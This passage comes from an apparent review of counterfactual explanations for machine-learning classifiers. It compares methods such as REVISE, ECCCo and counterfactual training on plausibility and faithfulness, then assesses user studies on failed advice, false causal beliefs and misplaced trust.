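| CLARITY | −2,210 | 105 | 79 |

REVISE produced the most probable latent codes but by far the least realistic images, while CLARITY produced the least probable codes and the most realistic images. A density score in latent space therefore needs a separate check on the decoded image. On handwritten digits, PLACE improved the log density from about −135 to −121, but the distance rose from about 13.8 to 16.0.

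Diffusion methods first add noise to the image, which erases some of its detail, and then remove the noise while steering towards the target class. Let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ be the noise that the diffusion model detects in the noisy image $x_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ the share of the original signal's variance that remains. As *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* explains, classifier guidance corrects this estimate at each step:

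$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y'\mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model keeps the image realistic while the classifier's gradient moves it towards the new class. Ordinary classifiers work badly on noisy images, so DiME estimates a clean image at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. Other methods are faster, but none guarantees that the result lies on the data manifold or that the change makes sense, since a classifier can respond to spurious variation even among realistic images.

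### Realism that comes from the generator

Dombrowski and colleagues require counterfactuals to be realistic because they want to know how a network behaves on the data it is meant for. Poyiadzi and colleagues add the practical concern that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, so an applicant who changes their details to match a counterfactual there may get the loan and then default. On this view, an unrealistic counterfactual is a poor explanation even when it changes the model's prediction.

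Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object that when a method relies on an autoencoder or a density estimate, that second model has learned what realistic inputs look like, but the classifier may not have. They illustrate this by turning a 9 into a 7 in three ways, using a simple network that classifies handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. The 2017 search returned an image almost identical to the original, a method that minimises the network's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network classified all three as 7s with high confidence, so its predictions give no reason to prefer the realistic one.

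Keeping a counterfactual close to the data can hide how the model uses a feature. Suppose a lending model computes a score of four times standardised income minus three times standardised spending and accepts anyone who reaches 2. For an average customer at (0, 0), the nearest counterfactual is (0.32, −0.24), with slightly more income and slightly less spending. If income and spending have a correlation of 0.9, the ideal flow instead leads to about (0.76, 0.35). Both points are ordinary, since roughly half of all customers are at least as unusual as either. But the flow's counterfactual raises spending even though higher spending lowers the score, so a reader could easily conclude that spending more does no harm.

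The flow's counterfactual is still correct, since the model would accept a customer with those values. It also shows what accepted customers similar to this one tend to look like, which is a reasonable thing to want to know. It is misleading only if the reader assumes that every change in it helps the customer get accepted.

Realistic counterfactuals can still reveal some of a model's faults, since any of these methods can produce one with a bolder watermark or two extra pets. But they hide how the model behaves away from the data, such as how it responds to faint noise. This matters less to a typical honest applicant than to a bank that expects fraud, or whose future customers will differ from its past ones.

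### Faithfulness and ECCCo

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of the target class, $p(x\mid y')$, and faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x\mid y')$, the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights.

An ordinary classifier is not designed to generate inputs, so they borrow a technique from energy-based modelling. The energy $\mathcal E_\theta(x\mid y')$ is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the target class, and inputs with low energy count as probable. To draw samples, one starts from a random input and repeats

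$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x\mathcal E_\theta(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is random noise and $\epsilon_j$ a step size. Unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance to such samples, just as implausibility is its average distance to real cases of the target class.

Their method, ECCCo, which appeared at a conference in 2024, searches for a counterfactual without a generative model. It minimises

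$$\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+\lambda_1 d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal E_\theta(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The energy term takes into account the absolute size of the raw scores, which the prediction loss ignores. Raw scores of 2 and −2 for two classes give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 8, about 98% and 2%, but the energy of the first class is much lower in the second case. The last term, $\Omega$, relies on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find all the labels that one cannot reasonably rule out for an input. ECCCo penalises counterfactuals for which more than one label remains.

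The table gives results on California Housing for networks with ordinary training and for joint energy models, which are networks that learn to generate inputs as well as classify them. Lower is better in every column. ECCCo+ is a variant of ECCCo that searches a simplified space made from the main directions of variation in the data.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
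|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful but the least plausible, lying more than three times as far from real cases as those from REVISE. For the joint energy models, the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappeared, and REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned plausible patterns, which would make ECCCo a test of what the model has learned.

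The evidence for this is suggestive but has gaps. ECCCo minimises energy, and the unfaithfulness score improves as counterfactuals get closer to low-energy samples, so ECCCo should do well on it. Even so, its advantage over REVISE for the ordinary networks was only about 7%. On handwritten digits the scores were nearly identical, ranging from 0.243 to 0.248 for one network and from 0.248 to 0.250 for another.

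An ordinary classifier also may not have learned a distribution of inputs. The lending model above has a linear score, so its energy keeps falling as income rises and spending drops. Its most "probable" accepted customer would have infinite income and spend nothing, and only the distance penalty stops ECCCo from moving towards that point. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots without proper regularisation. Some of its high implausibility on ordinary networks could therefore come from the energy term and not from meaningless patterns that the networks rely on. Drawing samples for the unfaithfulness score also requires the model's gradients, so Altmeyer and colleagues did not apply ECCCo to decision trees, although a gradient-free search could use the same penalties.

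### Changing the model instead

If implausible counterfactuals reflect faults in the model, one could try to repair the model. *Counterfactual Training*, by Altmeyer and other members of the same group, does this by generating counterfactuals during training and comparing them with real cases. For a real case $x^+$ of the target class and a finished counterfactual $x'$, it adds the penalty

$$\mathcal E_\theta(x^+\mid y')-\mathcal E_\theta(x'\mid y').$$

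Reducing this penalty raises the model's score for the real case and lowers its score for the counterfactual. The model becomes less likely to accept a point it had accepted without good support, so the next search has to find a different one. Once the counterfactuals resemble real cases, the two effects roughly cancel. Another term uses counterfactuals from the early stages of each search to train the model to resist small adversarial changes.

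Implausibility fell by between 6% and almost 60% on most datasets but did not change significantly on two. On one of these, Adult, there was still a 34% improvement on a second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real cases. The models also withstood adversarial attacks much better, and their ordinary accuracy hardly changed on most datasets.

Results from different methods of producing the training counterfactuals support Altmeyer's side of the dispute. ECCCo generally gave the best results, while REVISE gave smaller improvements and was more likely to make plausibility worse. This is consistent with a generator hiding the faults that training needs to correct, although the experiments do not isolate that cause.

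More plausible counterfactuals can be harder to find. On the Adult dataset, the share of searches that reached the target class fell from 99% to 68%. *Counterfactual Training* attributes such losses to the removal of implausible solutions that were easy to reach, and notes that longer searches would recover some of the losses.

The method can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. It treats the real case as having the same age as the counterfactual, so a mismatch in age adds no penalty and the model has to rely on other features. On Give Me Some Credit, counterfactuals with a fixed age became 66% closer to the input, but on a dataset of credit-card customers they became 18% more distant, even though the model had stopped using age altogether. Removing a feature's influence therefore does not by itself make a better decision easier to reach.

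### Applicants and developers

A loan applicant mainly needs advice that they can follow and that will still work when they apply again. Real cases, likelihood thresholds and paths through dense regions all help with this, and a somewhat larger change may be worth it if it makes acceptance more reliable. FACE seems the best match in principle because it finds a path to the counterfactual as well as the counterfactual itself. In the Adult comparison, however, FACE produced an actionable counterfactual for only 45% of inputs, whereas LiCE enforces actionability rules on every counterfactual it returns. Applicants also lose more than developers do when a method finds no counterfactual.

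A developer looking for faults, by contrast, needs to see the tiny, meaningless changes that flip a decision, so the method shouldn't discard them. An unrestricted search is the easiest way to expose such weaknesses, and ECCCo may show more about what the model associates with a class. A developer can also run a restricted and an unrestricted search on the same input. If the realistic counterfactual is much farther from the input than the unrestricted one, the model has a shortcut that real cases don't explain. Developers can also use counterfactual training, which applicants can't do because they cannot retrain a bank's model.

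The division is less clear when an applicant wants to contest a refusal. If the lending model marked them down for their spending, they need to know that, and the realistic counterfactual in which spending rises would hide it. The nearest counterfactual is more useful to them, even if few customers have ever made that exact change. A bank that shows only realistic examples therefore helps people reapply but may deprive them of the evidence they need to challenge the decision.

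## What is known about the effect on people

Researchers have seldom tested with people whether realistic counterfactuals serve applicants better. When Keane and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2021, only 36 of 117 papers included a user study. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 7 compared it with another method in a user study. Many of the other user studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which can show that counterfactuals help but not whether plausible ones help more.

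The alleged harm also takes several forms. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that its software would have accepted her if she had owned two more pets.

- She gets two pets and applies again, and the bank still refuses her. The advice has failed.
- She concludes that the software favours pet owners, when it does so only for a few applicants whose figures are very close to hers. She has a false picture of the model.
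- She comes to believe that keeping pets makes people better at repaying debts, which is a false belief about causes.
- She thinks better of the software because it gave her a reason, and her trust is misplaced.

Each can happen without the others. If the software favours pet owners in every case, the advice works and she understands the model correctly, but she may still draw the wrong conclusion about debt.

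### Advice that fails when someone follows it

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan discussed this harm in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). In Keane and colleagues' summary, counterfactuals will work only if someone connects a model's features to the things people do. A counterfactual changes the number in one column, but a loan applicant has to do something to change that number, and her action may also change other columns or have drawbacks that the bank never recorded. Williams and colleagues make the same argument and give the example of a better-paid job with worse health insurance.

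Implausibility can make this worse. The lending model described earlier accepts anyone whose standardised income exceeds their standardised spending by 2. Its nearest counterfactual for an average customer raises her income by one standard deviation and cuts her spending by one. If she finds the better job but her spending rises with her income as it does across the bank's customers, by 0.9 standard deviations for every one, the gap is only 0.1 and the bank refuses her again. Few customers earn a lot and spend little, which suggests that the two changes rarely go together, although a correlation across customers doesn't establish what will happen when one of them gets a raise.

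Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe three everyday inferences that a counterfactual may fail to support. In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it for two years. In doing so she assumes that

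- saving more than the extra $10,000, or earning more as well, will still work (monotonicity);
- the advice will still hold when she is 34 (stability of the counterfactual);
- and perhaps that similar applicants would succeed with similar changes (stability around the input).

If the model accepts anyone with a score $f(x)$ of at least $t$, the first assumption requires that $f(x'+\lambda e_j)\ge t$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$, where $e_j$ is an increase of one unit in feature $j$. The second requires a box around the counterfactual in which the model accepts everyone. That is, there must be lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$ for the features such that

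$$l<x'<u\quad\text{and}\quad f(x)\ge t\ \text{ for all } l<x<u.$$

Günther and colleagues present a random forest that violates these conditions. Its counterfactual involves working more hours, but working even longer puts the person back in the original class. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative about the model, in a formal sense defined in their earlier work.

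The closest possible counterfactual has neither kind because it lies exactly on the decision boundary. Every box around it, however small, contains refused points, and an applicant who starts slightly worse off can make the same change and still be refused. In practice, searches usually stop a little past the boundary, which leaves a thin margin.

Stability and plausibility are different properties, though. A customer with an income a million standard deviations above the mean may be deep inside a huge stable region, while a real customer near the boundary may have almost no margin. The two properties are more closely linked in a pocket of unsupported approvals, because the box can't be larger than the pocket.

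As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card, a short text in which the bank states which inferences are safe. In their sample, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the bank advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, any larger sum will also work, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of her dependants might. The card also states that applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and advice.

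The warning about the checking account is the useful part of the sample card, since few people would expect opening one to undo the benefit of saving. It leaves out how many past customers resemble the counterfactual and how long the bank will keep using the model. The card is easy to write for a decision tree, because each leaf is already defined by limits on the inputs. With most other models, the bank would have to search for those limits.

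Günther and colleagues argue for this harm but do not measure it. They show that the three inferences can fail for a model, but leave for future work how often people make these inferences and whether cards help. Measuring the harm would require following applicants who act on a counterfactual and then reapply.

### Feeding aliens

Researchers can more easily study whether people form a false picture of the model, because they can give people counterfactuals and then test how well those people predict or use the model. Kuhl and colleagues did this in 2022 with an online game, and knew of no earlier user study that had directly tested a plausibility constraint.

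Players ran a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and their pack of aliens grew or shrank depending on the combination. After every second round, the game showed players their last two choices, each with a counterfactual that would have given a better result. One group received the counterfactuals closest to their choices, and the other received computationally plausible ones, which in this study had to come from the training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more because representative examples should help people understand the data.

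Under the hidden rule, the pack's growth rate rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. A decision tree trained on examples of this rule calculated each result.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for the closest group and 50 for the plausible group. They excluded 10 from the closest group and 16 from the plausible group for playing too fast, failing attention checks or giving the same answers throughout, which left 74.

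Both groups improved, but the closest group had larger packs by the end, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Averaged over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.112), but the way it changed from round to round was (p = 0.017).

The evidence for round 11 is weaker than it looks. The paper appears to have swapped the test statistics for the last two rounds. When they are switched back, the reported p-value for round 11 (0.012) is uncorrected, and correcting for twelve rounds would raise it to about 0.14. The result for round 12 remains significant after correction.

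The game multiplied the pack by a growth rate between 0 and 2 in each round, so a few better choices in the middle of the game could produce a large difference at the end. The effect of 1.10 in the last round therefore doesn't mean that the closest group suddenly understood much more by then.

After the game, players judged which plants had mattered and rated the feedback. The table gives the averages, and none of the differences between the groups was significant.

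| Measure | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements about relevant plants, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct judgements about irrelevant plants, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Agreement that the feedback helped the pack grow | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Agreement that the player could use the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| Agreement that it would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 |

The closest group played better but was no better at explaining the rule. Only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing on the relevant plants. This is weak evidence of an advantage, since the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

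Kuhl and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. A closer counterfactual is easier to compare with one's own choice, and a near miss may motivate people to try harder. Players also knew nothing about what aliens eat, so no combination could seem more likely to them than another.

This does not show that implausible counterfactuals are harmless. The decision tree that produced the counterfactuals also determined how the pack grew, so the advice was guaranteed to be correct. Players could copy a suggested meal exactly, adding leaves of one plant did not change the amount of any other, and the tree stayed the same throughout. A loan applicant cannot rely on any of these conditions. The counterfactuals could also hardly give players false beliefs about causes, because the rules the tree had learned were the rules of the alien world.

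The closest counterfactuals were hardly implausible, either. The full dataset contained every combination of plants 100 times, for a total of 3,276,800 cases, and Kuhl and colleagues trained the tree on a sample of 10,922. That sample can have included at most a third of the possible combinations. If they drew it at random, the combinations it missed were no less plausible than those it included. The game therefore compared near counterfactuals with more distant ones, and none were implausible in the way that a negative income or a spike in a heart recording is. Its results do count against the assumption that restricting counterfactuals to real cases always helps people learn.

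### What people choose and produce

A 2022 study by Delaney and colleagues seems to contradict the results of the game. They showed people handwritten digits and simple doodles that a network had misclassified, and asked them to explain each error by editing the image. They compared these edits with the output of several algorithms, including the 2017 search, the prototype method and REVISE. People made larger changes than necessary and brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer such counterfactuals and find machine-generated ones implausible.

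But the counterfactuals people make are not necessarily the ones they prefer or learn from. Someone who corrects a badly drawn 9 knows what a 9 looks like and has little reason to stop as soon as the network's classification changes. This knowledge may also explain why the results differ from those of the game, where nobody knows what a typical alien meal looks like.

In a 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, each participant saw 12 pairs of counterfactual explanations and chose the more satisfying one in each pair. The explanations came from DiCE, which makes small changes and ignores plausibility, from FACE, which returns real cases, and from the researchers' own method, which lies between the two. They report that, contrary to conventional wisdom, people preferred counterfactuals far from the original case.

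The choices themselves do not establish this. The only significant result was on LUCAS, an artificial dataset about lung cancer, where people preferred DiCE, the method with the smallest changes, to FACE (p = 0.014). Correcting for the nine comparisons (three pairs of methods on three datasets) raises that p-value to about 0.13. On the Adult income data, people slightly preferred FACE to DiCE (p = 0.084), and on German Credit they slightly preferred the researchers' own method to both others.

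The claim about distance rests on participants' written reasons for their choices. On German Credit, the main reason was more detail in 28 of 430 answers and fewer changes in only 2. On Adult, the figures were at least 40 and 8 out of 573. Most answers mentioned neither, and a list of many changes can look thorough whether or not the changes are large. Some people chose the change they would mind least, such as the participant in the lung cancer task who wrote "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day".

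In a small 2025 study by Černý and colleagues, twenty bank customers rated explanations of why a system had recommended certain shops to them, based on their own card payments. This had the advantage that people judged explanations about themselves. Each explanation listed shops without which the recommendation would have dropped, and customers scored how much sense it made on a scale from 1 to 6. Five versions of the method, some with a likelihood model and some without, all averaged above 4.

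The best-rated version had no likelihood model, and it scored significantly higher than the two versions that added one to the same rule for lowering a recommendation. Under a stricter rule, adding the likelihood model made no significant difference. The best-rated version also gave the shortest explanations, averaging 3.0 shops, compared with 3.4 to 4.4 for the others. Customers said they liked short lists, so length may account for the whole difference in ratings.

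Some people ask for more detail and others for less, and which they want seems to depend on the subject. In the 2026 study by Liedeker and colleagues, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms. For obesity levels most correlations were positive, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. The researchers conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, participants marked 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no". Unless the researchers reversed this scale before calculating the correlations, the preferences are the opposite of those reported, including the one for high trust scores. In either case, the results differ between datasets.

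Combining metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of their seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model. On average, every kind of model predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean. Models this flexible easily overfit with so few explanations per dataset, so a larger study might find that the metrics have some predictive value.

The metrics leave out how much effort a change would require of the person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that users and designers may judge this effort differently. It reports a pilot with 20 people and a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications. It then proposes a two-stage model of how people evaluate and choose counterfactuals, and recommends measures that adapt to the individual.

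Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, also found that practical considerations best predicted satisfaction, namely whether the changes seemed feasible and whether the rater believed they would lead to the desired outcome. They analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people, excluding 10 of them for careless answers. Without these two predictors, the other five qualities, such as completeness and fairness, still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Because the same person gave all the ratings for an explanation, a generally good or bad impression could account for much of the agreement between them. The study also measured whether people believed the advice would work, and people can believe this even when the advice would fail.

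### False beliefs about causes

This harm has the clearest experimental evidence of the four. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The study used nine features. Some plausibly affect pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, and some are probably irrelevant, such as owning an office plant.

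The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these features and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect employees with the feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary.

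People who saw counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the change than people in either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). Compared with knowing the prediction alone, counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the feature predicted salary (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn infer that the explanations affected beliefs about causes and not just about correlations. The effect was small, so they repeated the experiment with 271 people and found the effect again.

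In the second experiment, half the participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a correlated feature does not necessarily cause a higher salary. The note made people who saw counterfactuals less willing to recommend the changes (p = 0.01), leaving them no more willing than people who had seen only the prediction. A bank could add such a note to an explanation card at almost no cost.

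The recommendations are an indirect measure of belief. A participant might recommend an office plant only because it is cheap and harmless, although for some features the researchers tried to prevent this by telling participants to assume that Tom had the money and time. The researchers also invented the features and the counterfactuals, so no real model was involved.

Tešić and Hahn did not compare plausible counterfactuals with implausible ones. In the first experiment, the effect was significant for the other seven features combined but not for education and employment sector. People already rated those two highly, which left little room for an increase, but the difference could also mean that odd explanations mislead people more because they introduce new ideas. A realistic counterfactual could also create the same false belief. For example, a counterfactual in which Tom rents a penthouse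 is realistic because many well-paid people do, but moving into one would not raise his pay.

### Misplaced trust

Several studies have measured trust, but trust is misplaced only if it exceeds what the system warrants. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that, in a task with a simulated app that gave advice about drinking and driving, people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones (an effect of 0.76 standard deviations) and trusted them more. According to Delaney and colleagues, the counterfactuals also improved people's understanding of the app's predictions, so the extra trust may have been reasonable.

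Domnich and colleagues describe two earlier studies with different results. Van der Waa and his colleagues found that counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's ability to predict the system's behaviour. Wang and Yin found better comprehension but no reliable increase in trust. The first result is the worrying one because people trusted the system more without a clear improvement in understanding. However, it concerns counterfactuals in general, so it does not show that implausible ones are worse.

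Implausible counterfactuals may be less likely to mislead users than plausible ones, because an absurd explanation shows the reader that something is wrong. Keane and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Lakkaraju and Bastani that people can be misled into trusting a model more when its explanations leave out sensitive features such as race and gender. That finding concerned factual explanations, but Barocas and colleagues raise a similar concern about counterfactuals. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, emphasising the features that are easiest to change may conceal that a decision still relies on features nobody can change. For example, an applicant who receives a sensible suggestion about her savings has little reason to ask whether the model also used her age.

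Černý and colleagues' study of bank customers shows how hard it is to judge trust from ratings alone. At the end of the study, most customers agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the recommendations better and made the process seem more reliable, and none disagreed. Yet the version they rated highest only lowers a shop's score below a threshold, which does not guarantee that the shop drops in the ranking. In the researchers' tests on public data, about 30% of explanations produced with this kind of threshold left the item among the top recommendations.
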